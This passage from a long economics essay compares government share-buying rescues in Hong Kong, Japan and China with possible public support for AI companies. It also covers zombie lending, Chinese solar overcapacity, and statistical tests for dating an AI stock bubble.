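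Higher share prices let companies raise money more cheaply, which was part of the purpose. *Bank of Japan Equity Purchases*, by Charoenwong, Morck and Wiwattanakantang, found that between 2011 and 2018, companies whose shares the bank bought more heavily issued more shares, but on average put the money into cash and short-term securities instead of factories or equipment. Badly governed companies did invest more, but their managers are the most likely to spend shareholders' money on poor projects.

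In September 2025, the Bank of Japan announced that it would sell its funds at a rate of ¥330 billion a year, measured at purchase price, to keep its sales to about 0.05% of trading. Jiji Press' *Japan’s Underlying Inflation Approaching 2 Pct* (2025) reported that Governor Kazuo Ueda said selling them all would take more than 100 years. The Nikkei still fell as much as 1.8% on the day of the announcement, partly because of talk of an interest rate rise.

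The Bank of Japan began selling its ETFs in January 2026. On 30 October it decided to raise sales to about ¥860 billion a year from January 2027, worth ¥2.46 trillion at market prices, which shortens the time needed to sell its holdings to 43 years (EconoTimes' *Bank of Japan Raises ETF Sales Pace*, 2026). The Nikkei closed 2.4% lower that day, but it had been down 3% in the morning, and technology shares were falling worldwide. The bank may pause its sales if markets become unsettled (金融界's *日本央行意外加速抛售ETF，股市为何反而解读为正面信号？*, 2026).

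The delay has been very profitable. The bank's funds were worth ¥113.1 trillion at the end of September 2026, including ¥76 trillion of unrealised gains. Those gains equal more than half of Japan's initial budget for the year, and Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi wants to use them to pay for her programme, according to 金融界's *日本央行ETF持仓浮盈半年飙涨33%！加速变现或为充盈日本政府“钱袋子”* (2026). This gives her government another reason to want share prices to stay high.

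### What separated rescue from delay

| | Hong Kong | Japan, 1990s | China | Bank of Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying | 14–28 August 1998 | from August 1992, on and off for a decade | from July 2015 | December 2010 to March 2024 |
| Amount | HK$118 billion | $9 billion to $36 billion in 1992 | 200 billion yuan or far more | about ¥37 trillion |
| Share of market | about a third of the circulating shares of 33 companies | roughly 0.5% to 2% | 4.3%, by the higher estimate | about 7% at one point |
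| Index at the start | 6,660 | 14,309 | 3,507 | about 10,200 |
| First effect | +18% in 10 trading days | +23% in 7 trading days | +18% in 11 trading days | small rises on days of buying |
| One year later | +102% | +47% | −15% | −17% |
| Five years later | +64% | +27% | −3% | +86% |
| Exit | mostly sold by 2002 | no planned end | no published timetable | 43 years at the new pace |

The changes start from the last close before the buying in Hong Kong, the low of 18 August 1992 in Japan, the low of 8 July 2015 in China, and the end of 2010 for the Bank of Japan's purchases. Starting from a low makes the results for Japan in 1992 and China in 2015 look slightly better.

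Share prices quickly rose by about a fifth during each of the three emergency purchases, so nobody could have told from the first few weeks which of them had rescued the market. Japan's still looked like a success after a year. Later prices also reflect everything else that happened to these economies, most clearly in the Bank of Japan's column. Prices fell in its first year of buying and had nearly doubled after five years, but the best estimate attributes little of that rise to its purchases.

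Shares can still be expensive after a large fall in price. Hong Kong's and Japan's indexes were both at least 60% below their peaks when the governments stepped in, but Japanese shares still cost more than 30 times a year's profits, while Hong Kong's cost roughly 10 times. The comparison is rough because profits were depressed in Japan and about to fall in Hong Kong, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that Japan was supporting prices that were still high. Shanghai's index was still about 70% higher than a year earlier when China banned large owners from selling.

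The effect of the purchases also depended on the source of the trouble. In Hong Kong, much of the selling came from investors with borrowed money, who could be forced to leave the market. Japan's trouble was bad loans, which buying shares did not remove. Higher share prices gave the banks a chance to raise capital and admit their losses, but the ministry waited for a recovery instead.

Hong Kong also stopped buying after two weeks and had started selling within 15 months. This let private investors set prices again, and they would soon have exposed the mistake if the government had overpaid. The quick exit does not show that the purchase was wise. In Japan, each purchase made it easier to demand another. The Bank of Japan's gains show that a long holding can still be a good investment, but the bank bought after two decades of weak prices, and profit alone does not prove that the market needed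 its help.

Hong Kong may have been lucky. If Russia had not defaulted, the speculators might have stayed, and the government might have had to keep buying well beyond two weeks, as Japan did. This one success depended partly on events abroad, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

### How far the cases apply to AI

The Japanese studies suggest that supporting listed AI companies by buying their shares would be extremely expensive. If buying 1% of a company raises its price by 1%, each dollar spent adds about a dollar to its market value. Nvidia lost around $500 billion in market value on 20 November 2026. At that rate, reversing the fall would have taken about the same amount, or 17 times what the US government had spent on its entire portfolio of company stakes. Jensen Huang's return three days later more than reversed the fall without any public money.

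The estimate is based on a central bank's purchases of shares in hundreds of companies, which followed a known formula. Investors would also see a surprise purchase of Nvidia shares alone as a sign that the government cared about the company, so the purchase could move the price much more. Small companies' share prices jumped for this reason after the government took stakes in them, but most of the jumps faded.

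A small purchase in a funding round can reset the whole valuation of a private company such as OpenAI. None of the four Asian programmes could raise prices with so little money. But a stake in a private company would also be harder to sell. Hong Kong could sell through an index fund because the shares it had bought traded every day, while a government with a large stake in a private developer would have to wait for a stock exchange listing or find a single large buyer.

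A government that made a bad purchase of AI shares also could not count on them recovering over time. The Bank of Japan can plan to hold its funds for decades because an index replaces companies that fail. But a single AI developer may lose its market to a rival, and the servers in a data centre last about six years. Buying shares also does not find tenants for data centres that companies have planned but not yet built. If customers do not come, a higher share price gives the builders more time but leaves them with the same bad assets, the position Japan's banks were in.

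AI companies would probably use higher share prices differently from the Japanese companies that Charoenwong and colleagues studied, which had few projects they wanted to fund and kept the cash. The big AI builders already spend more than their operations bring in, so they would be more likely to put new money into chips and buildings. That would make the support more effective as industrial policy, but more wasteful if the shares were already overvalued.

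Some public support for AI-related shares already exists, but it is shrinking. The Bank of Japan owns an unusually large part of Japan's big technology companies. When it announced in 2025 that it would sell its holdings, a strategist quoted by China Daily (2025) expected the sales to put pressure mainly on those companies' shares. The bank is due to start selling faster in January 2027, less than three months after AI shares fell around the world. The market should absorb the sales easily because they will make up only 0.1% of trading, and the bank can stop selling if it does not.

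## What delayed correction costs, and what it can leave behind

The lasting damage from an overvalued market comes mostly from what companies build while prices are high, not from the later fall in share prices, which destroys no buildings or machines. The workers and materials that go into an unneeded data centre cannot go into anything else, and the longer the correction takes, the more unneeded data centres companies can build.

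### Why lenders keep funding bad projects

In the 1970s the Hungarian economist János Kornai noticed that state-owned firms in socialist economies paid little attention to losses because they expected the state to cover them. He called this a soft budget constraint. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) showed that a lender interested only in profit can create the same problem.

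Suppose a developer borrows $1 billion to build a data centre. If the project is bad, it will need another $1 billion to finish, and the finished site will be worth only $1.3 billion. A lender who knew this at the start would refuse, because the project loses $700 million. But the lender finds out only after lending the first $1 billion, which is by then a sunk cost that no later decision can recover. If the lender stops, it loses the whole $1 billion. It therefore lends the second $1 billion, because getting back $1.3 billion cuts its total loss to $700 million.

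The developer knew all along that the project was bad. In the model, the developer gains pay or reputation if the project is completed and ends up worse off if the lender stops halfway. A believable threat to stop would keep bad projects from starting, but nobody believes the threat because stopping would cost the lender another $300 million. Suppose the lender funds ten projects. The eight good ones make $200 million each, or $1.6 billion in total, and the two bad ones lose $1.4 billion in total. The lender still makes $200 million overall, so it keeps lending to everyone.

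Small lenders find it easier to refuse further funding. A lender that has already spent all its money has to get the second $1 billion from someone else. Because it must then share the proceeds, it has less reason to supervise the project closely, and the finished site is worth less. If poor supervision cuts the site's expected value to $900 million, nobody will pay $1 billion to finish it, and a developer who foresees this will not start the project.

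A government finds it harder to refuse than a private lender does, because it also cares about jobs and local suppliers. If it values those at $200 million, it will finish even the $900 million site.

One advantage of funding data centres with bonds is that hundreds of bondholders would struggle to agree on putting more money into an empty building. A public guarantee removes that discipline. Nvidia's investments in its own customers may weaken it too, because Nvidia also profits from the chips they buy.

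Refusing further funding also has a drawback. Dewatripont and Maskin found that small lenders turn away good projects that take a long time to pay off, so capable developers choose quicker and less profitable ones. Some AI research may need a patient backer, even though such backers also find it hard to stop funding a project.

### Japan's zombie firms

The Japanese banks that the government was trying to protect in the 1990s had another reason to keep lending. A bank usually had to set aside 70% of a loan's value once it classified the loan as at risk, but at most 15% if it restructured the loan, for example by cutting the interest rate. Banks that were short of capital therefore kept supporting insolvent borrowers, which economists call zombies.

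Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap (2008), in *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan*, identified zombie firms from published accounts. For each listed firm, they calculated the lowest interest bill a very safe borrower could expect, using banks' best lending rates and the lowest rates on recent bonds. They counted a firm as a zombie if it paid less than that. If the lowest plausible bill was ¥2 billion and the firm paid ¥1.5 billion, someone was probably subsidising it. They deliberately left profits out of the test, because otherwise industries full of zombies would have looked weak by definition.

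By the early 2000s, about 30% of the listed firms in the study were zombies, and they held about 15% of the assets. Zombies kept selling, which held prices down, and kept staff whom better firms could have hired. Competitors that should have gained the zombies' market share instead earned less and had less reason to grow.

When zombie firms' share of an industry's assets rose by ten percentage points, healthy firms there cut their yearly investment by about 2.3% of their capital. Healthy firms in the worst-affected industries typically invested 9% to 22% of their capital a year. Over ten years, a typical healthy wholesaler missed out on investment worth 43% of its capital, or more than three and a half years of normal investment. A more cautious estimate is 17%.

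An industry with many zombies may simply be a bad one to invest in. To allow for this, Caballero and colleagues compared healthy firms with zombies in the same industry and year, and accounted for each firm's sales growth. The effect on investment remained, but the effect on hiring became too weak to distinguish from chance.

Peek and Chakraborty, in *Lending to Unhealthy Firms*, object that some of these firms were short of money but still productive, so lending to them was not necessarily a waste if they used the money to invest or become more efficient. The same distinction applies to AI. A neocloud that has rented out all its servers but borrowed too much may need only new owners and less debt, whereas a cheaper loan to one with idle servers keeps them idle for longer.

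### Two gluts in Chinese solar power

Solar panels were the most subsidised industrial product in the world between 2005 and 2024, according to the OECD brief *Subsidies and the solar panel industry* (2026). The brief concludes that the scale of China's subsidies helped keep investment in new factories going regardless of market conditions.

The first solar glut came after Chinese manufacturers borrowed heavily to expand in 2009 and 2010, when they exported 90% of their output. European governments then cut their solar subsidies, and the United States imposed duties on Chinese panels. According to CSIS's *China's Solar Industry Is in Upheaval*, hundreds of Chinese firms stopped operating, and two giants, Suntech and LDK, collapsed in 2013. The Chinese government saved the industry by setting ambitious targets for installing panels at home and agreeing on export prices with the European Union.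 The rescue gave the industry time for world demand to grow, and by 2024 China made 86% of the world's solar panels and 93% of its polysilicon, the purified silicon used to make them.

The second glut followed China's promise in 2020 to cut its carbon emissions. Local governments offered land, tax breaks and finance, and companies built far more factories than they needed. By 2024 the world's factories could make more than twice as many solar modules as customers installed. Module prices halved in 2023 and fell another 25% in 2024. Polysilicon fell from 230,000 yuan a tonne to 65,000 in 2023, and then to about 39,000.

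Low prices have been slow to close factories. CSIS counts more than 40 smaller firms that went bankrupt, were sold or left the industry, and the five largest cut their workforce by over 30% in 2024. TaiyangNews' *PV Market Faces Lower Demand And Persistent Overcapacity* quotes an analyst saying that mergers have barely changed total capacity. China can still make about three times as much polysilicon as the market needs.

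Local governments are part of the reason excess solar capacity persists. A city that lets its factory close loses the jobs and taxes, while factories in other cities benefit from higher prices. Wang Bohua of the China Photovoltaic Industry Association asked local governments to control "unreasonable bailout behaviours", according to Dialogue Earth's *Solar PV manufacturers struggling in 2024*. The industry has since set up a fund with 3 billion yuan of capital to buy and retire about a third of polysilicon capacity.

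Chinese solar manufacturers have continued to lose money. Tongwei, a large polysilicon producer, lost 7 billion yuan in 2024 and expected to lose 9 to 10 billion in 2025 (TaiyangNews, *Top Chinese Module Makers Expect Losses To Continue In 2025*). In September 2026, polysilicon was selling on average for less than it cost to make, and regulators were preparing to police sales below cost (Caixin Global, *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry*, 2026). By November, more than 90% of China's major solar manufacturers were reporting net losses (*Over 90% of China's solar supply chain is reporting losses, says IEA*, 2026).

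Growing demand is not helping the industry recover this time. China installed 66% fewer solar panels in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2025, although Caixin Global's *Chart of the Day* (2026) notes that the 2025 period was unusually busy.

It is hard to say how much of the second glut came from subsidies. The OECD estimates that Chinese firms across the industries it sampled received support worth 2.4% of their revenue, about two-thirds of it through cheap loans. In Caixin Global's *Economist Challenges OECD View That Subsidies Fueled China's Emerging Industries* (2026), an economist named Guo objects that the OECD compared those loans with an ordinary market rate, when nearly half of Chinese loans charge less than that. Without the loans, the estimate would drop to about 0.8%. Solar manufacturers in OECD countries also received larger subsidies than Chinese ones in 2023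 and 2024, according to BOFIT (2026), a research institute at Finland's central bank, but the Chinese factories already existed by then.

The glut has also had large benefits. Very low prices have helped people around the world install solar power, and China's share of solar patent applications rose from 13% in 2004 to about 65% in 2024. A government that wanted cheap solar power might consider this a success, even though shareholders, workers and foreign competitors have borne much of the cost.

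### What AI building uses up

An unneeded solar factory or power line can still be used if customers appear later, but servers last only about six years. US spending on AI is expected to reach almost $600 billion in 2026. If all builders divided it as Alphabet divides its spending on technical infrastructure, about $390 billion would go on servers and networking equipment and $210 billion on buildings and other long-lived assets. If all of it stood idle for three years, the servers would lose half their value, or $195 billion, and buildings that last 30 years would lose a tenth, or $21 billion. Most of the equipment is in use, so the real loss would be much smaller, but about nine-tenths of it would come from the servers.

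AI companies also compete with other buyers for things that are slow to produce. Factories and hospitals face the same long waits for transformers that OpenAI described to the White House. AI servers need memory chips, which also go into phones and ordinary computers, and new memory plants take years to build.

Suppose memory makers can produce 100 million chips a year, and AI companies increase their purchases from 30 million to 40 million. That leaves 60 million for everyone else instead of 70 million. If a 10% price rise normally leads these buyers to buy 5% less, the price has to rise by about a third to cut their purchases that much. Economists call this crowding out. Markets should work this way if the chips are more useful in AI than in phones, but the result is wasteful if AI companies can outbid other buyers only because investors or governments have given them too much money.

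Workers can lose too. Johan Hombert and Adrien Matray studied skilled French workers who started their careers in the technology sector during the late-1990s boom. They earned more than similar workers at first but less 15 years later, which suggests that some of their skills had gone out of date. If government support prolongs an AI boom, more people will choose careers based on wages that may not last.

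Public investments pass some of the losses on to taxpayers. *When Uncle Sam Turns Venture Capitalist, What Could Go Wrong?* (Varney, 2026) reports that Ascend Elements, a battery recycler, filed for bankruptcy in April 2026 after receiving federal grants, and that taxpayers lost nearly $320 million. Steven Kaplan of the University of Chicago told Varney that governments usually lack the best information, choose investments for political reasons and do not reward their staff for good ones. One bankruptcy does not prove him right, since private venture funds also expect many of their companies to fail.

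An AI slump could also lower the value of the government's Intel shares, reduce tax receipts and make it harder for some power companies to repay public loans. The government might face all of these losses while deciding whether to pay for a rescue.

### Can a bubble be worth having?

Private investors may spend too little on research because other people share the benefits. Suppose a research project costs $100 million and will bring the company $80 million. It will also bring $70 million in benefits to other companies that learn from it and customers who get better products. The net public gain is $50 million, but an investor who forecasts the company's earnings correctly won't fund the project. If a bubble makes investors value those earnings 40% too highly, they will value them at $112 million and fund it.

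The 40% comes from *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation* (Haddad, Ho and Loualiche, 2022), a study of more than a million US patents. The study treated an industry as being in a bubble if its shares had returned at least 100% and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points over two years, and had also returned more than 50% over five years. There were 74 such cases between 1962 and 2017, each a single industry in a single year.

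The number of patents in a technology rose by 15% during bubbles. A new patent also raised its owner's share price by about 40% more than the company's later results justified. The link between patents' citations by later patents and their owners' profits did not change, so the patents were apparently no worse than usual, and investors seem to have paid too much for real innovations.

Bubbles also hid some of the harm that innovation does to competitors. A new product often takes sales from competitors, whose share prices normally fall. Haddad and colleagues found that during bubbles, competitors still lost sales but their share prices did not fall. They suggest that each company's shareholders believed their own company would win. If $50 million of the $80 million in the example comes from competitors' profits, the public gain disappears.

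The study supports the view that bubbles and innovation occur together, but the bubbles may not cause the innovation. A real breakthrough could raise both share prices and the number of patents, and the test for a bubble will sometimes flag a boom that was fully justified. Weighing a 15% rise in patents against investors' losses would also require knowing what the extra patents were worth to the public.

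Defenders of bubbles also point to the infrastructure that past ones financed. British railway shares lost more than half their value after the mania of the 1840s, but trains used many of the new lines for generations. US telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s than anyone then needed, and several went bankrupt. Internet companies later used much of that cable to carry video and other traffic.

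The closest equivalents in AI are power lines, grid connections and buildings. Research may be worth even more, because a better way to train a model does not wear out. These are good reasons to think an AI bubble, if there is one, would not be a total waste.

They are weaker reasons to postpone its end. The cables survived the crash, and bankruptcy let new owners buy them for a fraction of their original cost and charge customers less. A government that kept the original owners in business would have delayed this. It would also have paid for extra cable, which was probably worth less to the public than the first cables. A government that wants to pay for research that benefits everyone can do so with a research grant, without also raising the price of every data centre.

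### When waiting pays

Supporters of delay hope that earnings will rise enough to justify today's prices, but growth that investors already expect helps less than it seems to. At a 10% discount rate, the fundamental value of a company that doesn't yet pay its owners anything rises 10% a year simply because its future profits are a year closer. It rises faster than that only if the company's prospects turn out better than expected.

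Suppose AI companies are worth $1 trillion but investors value them at $1.5 trillion, so the gap is $500 billion. Three years of support could change it in very different ways:

| Prices | Fundamental value | Gap after three years |
|---|---|---|
| flat | grows 15% a year | none |
| flat | grows 10% a year | $169 billion |
| grow 10% a year | grows 10% a year | $666 billion |
| grow 10% a year | grows 5% a year | $839 billion |

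Support that stops prices from falling can help if prices then stay flat for several years. If the support instead starts another boom, the eventual loss will be larger, even if the companies do as well as expected.

The same is true of building. Suppose companies spend $600 billion a year while the correction is delayed, and a fifth of what they build turns out to be unneeded and loses half its value. Each year of delay then wastes $60 billion. The waste is smaller if companies build more slowly during the delay. A sudden crash can also waste money, because frightened lenders may cut off useful projects along with bad ones. In that case, a short delay might save more than it costs.

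Whether to sell a loss-making data centre now or keep it open depends on how quickly its assets lose value. Suppose a site would sell for $400 million today, and keeping it open for two more years would cost $100 million. If demand catches up by then, the site will be worth $900 million. If it does not, and most of the site's value is in its servers, the site will be worth $200 million. Ignoring interest, waiting makes sense only if the chance that demand will catch up is above about 43%. If most of the value is in buildings and power connections that would still sell for $400 million, a chance above 20% is enough.

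An owner who expects the government to cover the losses will wait even if demand is far less likely to recover. The government would pay for the wait, while the owner would keep the $900 million site if demand did recover.

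## Why the end of a supported bubble is hard to date

Whether it pays to keep a loss-making data centre open depends partly on how long investors will continue to fund the boom. Even an investor who knew the exact chance of a crash in any given year could not predict the year it would happen. In practice, investors do not know that chance, and public support adds another unknown.

### Known odds, unknown date

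Suppose a bubble has a 10% chance of bursting each year, as in the simplest rational-bubble model. The chance that it survives for t years is 0.9 to the power of t, which falls to one half after 6.6 years. There is a 10% chance that it ends within one year and a 10% chance that it lasts more than about 22. A forecaster who says the bubble will end between one and about 22 years from now therefore has only an 80% chance of being right.

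Suppose a supported bubble has a 10% chance of bursting in each year that it survives to. The next year is then always the most likely one for the crash, because the bubble can burst in a later year only if it survives until then. The chance is 10% for the first year, 9% for the second and 8.1% for the third. Even so, a forecast that the bubble will burst within a year has a 90% chance of being wrong. If the bubble survives the year, the forecast for the following year is the same.

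Public support delays a crash and also makes its date harder to predict. If the probability of a crash is 20% each year, the middle 80% of possible crash dates fall between about six months and ten years away. If support cuts the annual probability to 10%, that range becomes roughly twice as wide.

A forecaster also has to estimate the risk of a crash, and a long calm can make that risk look lower than it is. Suppose the yearly probability of a crash is either 5% or 20%, and both seem equally likely at first. The estimate for the first year is 12.5%. After five years without a crash, the chance that the true figure is 5% has risen to about 70%, and the estimate for the next year has fallen to 9.5%. This reasoning is sound, but if the true figure is 20%, the yearly risk hasn't fallen and the bubble has had five more years to grow.

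### Testing the price and the model together

All of this assumes that there is a bubble. To show that, an analyst has to compare the price with fundamental value, which nobody can observe, so the analyst has to estimate it with a model. As *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* describes and the economist Eugene Fama has long stressed, every test of whether a price is wrong is therefore also a test of the model.

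For the firm in the steady-growth example, a price of $250 billion is too high if growth is 5% and right if growth is 6%. Past results are rarely precise enough to distinguish between two rates that close. If a firm's growth typically varies by 15 percentage points from year to year, and each year is independent, the average over ten years is uncertain by almost five points. Reducing that uncertainty to one point would take 225 years of data.

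### Looking for explosive prices

Statisticians can avoid estimating fundamental value by looking at the pattern of prices instead. The most widely used method comes from Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu, who published it in 2015. In its simplest form, it estimates

change in log price = a + b × last month's log price + noise

Logarithms turn equal percentage changes into equal steps. If b is zero, the price follows a random walk, so its level doesn't help predict its next move. If b is above zero, growth speeds up as the price rises. For example, suppose b is 0.03 and expected growth is zero at the starting price. Expected growth is then about 2% a month once the price has doubled and about 4% once it has quadrupled. The test treats this acceleration as a sign of a bubble.

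The researchers repeat the calculation for many start and end dates and keep the largest result. They then compare it with results from simulated random walks, which contain no bubbles. Only one in ten of these simulations produces a result above the 10% critical value.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, applied the test to the inflation-adjusted Nasdaq Composite, using monthly data from 1975 to 2025. The statistic was 2.199, above the 10% critical value of 1.996 but below the 5% value of 2.239. The test dated the explosive growth to between November 1999 and March 2000, during the internet boom, and found no such episode in 2020–2025, so the high statistic is not evidence of an AI bubble.

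The test also has trouble detecting a short boom. Each period tested had to cover at least 50 months, so any period ending in December 2025 began by November 2021 and included the steep fall in technology shares in 2022. The test therefore could not isolate the rise that followed the release of ChatGPT.

A new technology can also cause the standard test to report a bubble when there is none. Chen and colleagues simulated an economy in which a technology raises dividend growth for some years before its effect fades. Investors pay in advance for the fast growth, so prices rise at an increasing rate as the period of fast growth approaches. The test wrongly reported a bubble in at least 93% of these simulations.

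To allow for this, they estimated how the Nasdaq moved with investment in information technology, productivity and patents between 2006 and 2019. They used that relationship to predict the index for 2020–2025, then tested the gap between the actual index and the prediction. The test statistic was −0.275, far below the 10% critical value of 1.810. On average, the Nasdaq was about 17% lower than predicted.

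Chen and colleagues found no explosive growth in the Nasdaq beyond what their measures predicted, but this is weaker evidence against a bubble than it seems. They estimate that 10% more technology investment goes with a Nasdaq about 23% higher. If high share prices or public subsidies pay for unneeded data centres, that spending raises the predicted index and makes the real one look cheap. They acknowledge that a boom can feed into their measures in this way, so they do not claim that speculation is absent.

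### Why single shares give different answers

Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, studied daily prices of 12 companies exposed to AI, focusing on the period after 2020. Their version of the test accounts for calm and turbulent periods, because larger price swings can cause a false positive in an ordinary test. It also uses separate thresholds for the start and end of a bubble. They found no bubble in the Nasdaq in 2020–2026, but six of the 12 companies had one in 2022–2026. With an older test that ignores changes in turbulence, the count was 11 of the 12.

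The earlier *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom* (Basele, Phillips and Shi, 2025) did find a bubble in the Nasdaq and in six of seven large technology companies. Phillips helped invent the standard test for bubbles, so the disagreement is not simply between the test's supporters and its critics.

| Study | Nasdaq in the AI boom | Single companies |
|---|---|---|
| Basele and colleagues | bubble, December 2022 to January 2025 | six of seven |
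| Chen and colleagues | none, 2020–2025 | four of seven; two of seven after adjusting for each company's revenue and research |
| Sarkar and Wells | none, 2020–2026 | six of 12 |

A bubble in a few companies can be hard to see in a stock index. If one of ten equally large companies quadruples in value while the other nine gain 10%, the index rises by 39%, which could also happen in an ordinary strong period. Companies can also boom at different times. Sarkar and Wells date Nvidia's bubble from November 2023 to September 2024, while those in Alphabet, the chipmaker TSMC and the memory maker Micron began in autumn 2025 and were still going when the study's data ended.

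Testing more shares also produces more false alarms. If each of 12 companies has a 10% chance of a false alarm, and the results are independent, the chance of at least one is 72%. False alarms could explain one or two of the bubbles that Sarkar and Wells found, but probably not all six.

Investors could easily misread the end dates too. Sarkar and Wells date the "collapse" of Nvidia's bubble to September 2024, but in their own data the share price reached a high of $147 two months later. By October 2026 the company was worth about $5.7 trillion. In their test, a "collapse" means only that explosive growth has stopped, which can happen without a lasting fall. Their method also tests for only one bubble per share, so it could not have detected a second one in Nvidia.

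*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, the third of these studies from 2026, reviews evidence on prices, revenue and investment but makes no new estimates. It concludes that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of the industry. In its assessment, the risk is greatest among private developers, application companies with thin profits and speculative data centres. Most of these are private companies with no daily share price, so price tests cannot be used on them.

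### A formula with a date in it

The tests above can date a boom that has already begun. The log-periodic model, developed by the physicist Didier Sornette and his collaborators, tries to estimate when it will end:

log price = A + B(T − t)^m + C(T − t)^m × cos(ω log(T − t) − φ)

Here t is today's date and T is the critical time, when a crash is most likely. With B negative and m between 0 and 1, the second term makes growth speed up as T approaches. The last term adds waves that get shorter as T approaches. For instance, if each gap between peaks is half as long as the one before, the waves might peak 16, 8, 4 and 2 months before T.

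An analyst can extend this pattern to predict when the bubble will end, but a small error in dating a peak can shift the prediction by months. Suppose waves peak in months 0, 8 and 12. The gap halves from eight months to four, so the remaining gaps would be two months, one month and so on. These add up to four months, which puts the critical time at month 16. If the third peak were dated one month later, at month 13, the gaps would shrink more slowly and the critical time would move to just past month 21, more than five months later.

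*Universal Dynamics of Financial Bubbles in Isolated Markets (2025)* lists successful applications of the formula to the crashes of 1929, 1987 and 2000, among others. It also includes the fall in US shares at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, which is a reason for caution. Share prices may have been fragile, but they could not have shown when a virus would spread. The formula has seven adjustable numbers, so it can fit many price histories after the event.

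*When Is Log-Periodic Power-Law Analysis Useful for Predicting Network Collapse? (2026)* examined the same kind of formula in simulated networks. The formula gave accurate early forecasts when the failures followed the log-periodic pattern, but when they did not, a close fit could still create false confidence. Share markets differ from networks, but a close fit can mislead there too. A sudden public loan or rescue could also break a pattern that had been real until then.

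### How often do steep rises end in a crash?

Fama doubts that anyone can identify bubbles in advance, because industries whose shares have soared do not, on average, do badly afterwards. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) tested this on US industries between 1928 and 2012 in *Bubbles for Fama*. They found 40 cases in which an industry's shares had returned at least 100% in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They defined a crash as a fall of 40% or more within the next two years.

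Of the 40 cases, 21 ended in a crash within the period measured and 19 did not. Returns averaged 7% over the next year and zero over two years. Fama was therefore right about the average, but it combines large losses with large gains. Healthcare shares, for example, more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, rose another 70% over the next two years and did not fall significantly until 1981.

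A crash was more likely after a larger rise. When an industry had beaten the market by 50 percentage points in two years, the chance of a crash was 20%. At 100 points it was 53%, and at 150 it was 80%. These odds help in judging risk, but they are little help in predicting when a crash will come. In the 21 cases that ended in a crash, prices peaked an average of six months after the first signal, at an average of 30% above their level at the signal. Some industries had already peaked by then, while one kept rising for 17 months.

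An investor who sold computer hardware shares in March 1999, at the first signal, missed a gain of 113%. The shares then fell, and after two years they were 32% below the selling price, so selling had been the right decision. Waiting for the fall to begin would not have been safe either, because in 17 of the 21 crashes the affected industry lost at least 20% in a single month.

Several of the 40 cases also belong to the same booms, such as the late 1920s and the internet bubble, so they are not 40 independent tests. Greenwood and colleagues found similar odds abroad, where 53 of 107 steep rises ended in a crash, although many of those rises also came from shared booms.

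The paper's figures do not apply directly to the Nasdaq, because the index covers many industries and rose by roughly half in the two years before its October 2026 record, well short of the paper's threshold. Chip shares alone might be a closer match.

### When the government is part of the forecast

Most of the run-ups in these studies ended without a government trying hard to keep prices up. When officials might step in, an investor also has to predict what they will do and whether anyone will stop them. Voters can replace them, and courts can undo their deals, as a Delaware judge might do with the Intel deal. Borrowing $500 billion for a rescue at the early December ten-year Treasury yield would cost about $25 billion a year in interest. A government might consider that affordable one year but not the next.

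Investors know the date of an election in advance, but its effect can still surprise them. The Nasdaq rose the day after the November midterms, then fell sharply the day after that. In *Nasdaq set to confirm correction as AI spending worries mount* (Hathi and Cherian, 2026), Sameer Samana of Wells Fargo Investment Institute said that a complete change of party control could bring uncertainty and abrupt policy changes. A month later, the portfolio manager Jed Ellerbroek told Xinhua that investors were "struggling to price the importance of congressional anger at Nvidia".

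Past interventions give no reliable estimate of how far a market must fall before a government steps in. President Trump paused most of his new tariffs in April 2025, when the S&P 500 was about 19% below its record. He pressed Nvidia to take back Jensen Huang when the Nasdaq was about 18% below its record. These are only two cases, and neither involved public money. Hong Kong and Japan did not start buying shares until their markets had fallen by about 60%.

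A credible promise to buy shares may also prevent the fall that would have tested it. Suppose everyone is certain that the government will buy any number of AI shares at $80. An investor who pays $82 can lose only $2 a share and might gain much more, so buyers step in before the price reaches $80, and the government spends nothing. A forecaster who understood the policy could still wrongly predict a fall to $80 followed by a rescue.

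Doubt about whether the government will buy can change this. If investors see a 30% chance that it will not, and think the price would then fall to $60, the shares are worth only 0.7 × $80 + 0.3 × $60, or $74, once a serious sell-off begins. Nobody will pay $82, and the price falls far enough to force the government to decide whether to buy. The same policy can therefore lead to a calm market or an expensive rescue, depending on what investors believe, and a single speech could change their minds.

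Officials face a similar problem when they use share prices to decide whether to help. Philip Bond, Itay Goldstein and Edward Simpson Prescott analysed it in *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (2010). Suppose one company has a minor problem and is worth $60 a share. Another is in serious trouble and is worth $40 a share without a rescue and $60 with one. If investors expect the government to rescue the second company, both companies' shares trade at $60, and the government cannot tell from the price which one needs help. If it then does nothing, the second company's shares fall to $40.

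### What happened after earlier warnings

On 5 December 1996 Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, asked in a speech how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed up share prices too far. Investors took the question as a warning, although he did not predict a crash. The Nasdaq stood at about 1,300 at the time and peaked more than three years later, in March 2000, at 5,049, almost four times as high.

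By October 2002 the Nasdaq had fallen to 1,114, 14% below its level at the time of the speech. Someone who sold Nasdaq shares in 1996 and never bought back had avoided a loss, but only after waiting nearly six years. The broader S&P 500 more than doubled after the speech and was still above its 1996 level at the bottom of the crash, so a warning that was right about the most expensive shares could still lead an investor to sell the wrong ones.

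Even after the Nasdaq peaked, nobody could be sure the boom was over. The index fell 37% by late May 2000, then rose 35% by mid-July. An investor who bought back in during that recovery had lost almost three-quarters of their money by October 2002.

On 8 October 2025, the Bank of England said that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased and that the valuations of AI companies looked stretched. On the same day, Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, compared share valuations with those of the internet boom. The Nasdaq closed at about 23,043 that day and then rose about 20% to its record of 27,599.89 on 6 October 2026.

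In November 2025, Euronews (2025) described private investors as starkly divided over whether AI was in a bubble. City AM's *AI bubble fears* reports that Bret Taylor, the chairman of OpenAI, said that AI would transform the economy and that "we're also in a bubble". An investor who believes both claims has no obvious date on which to sell.

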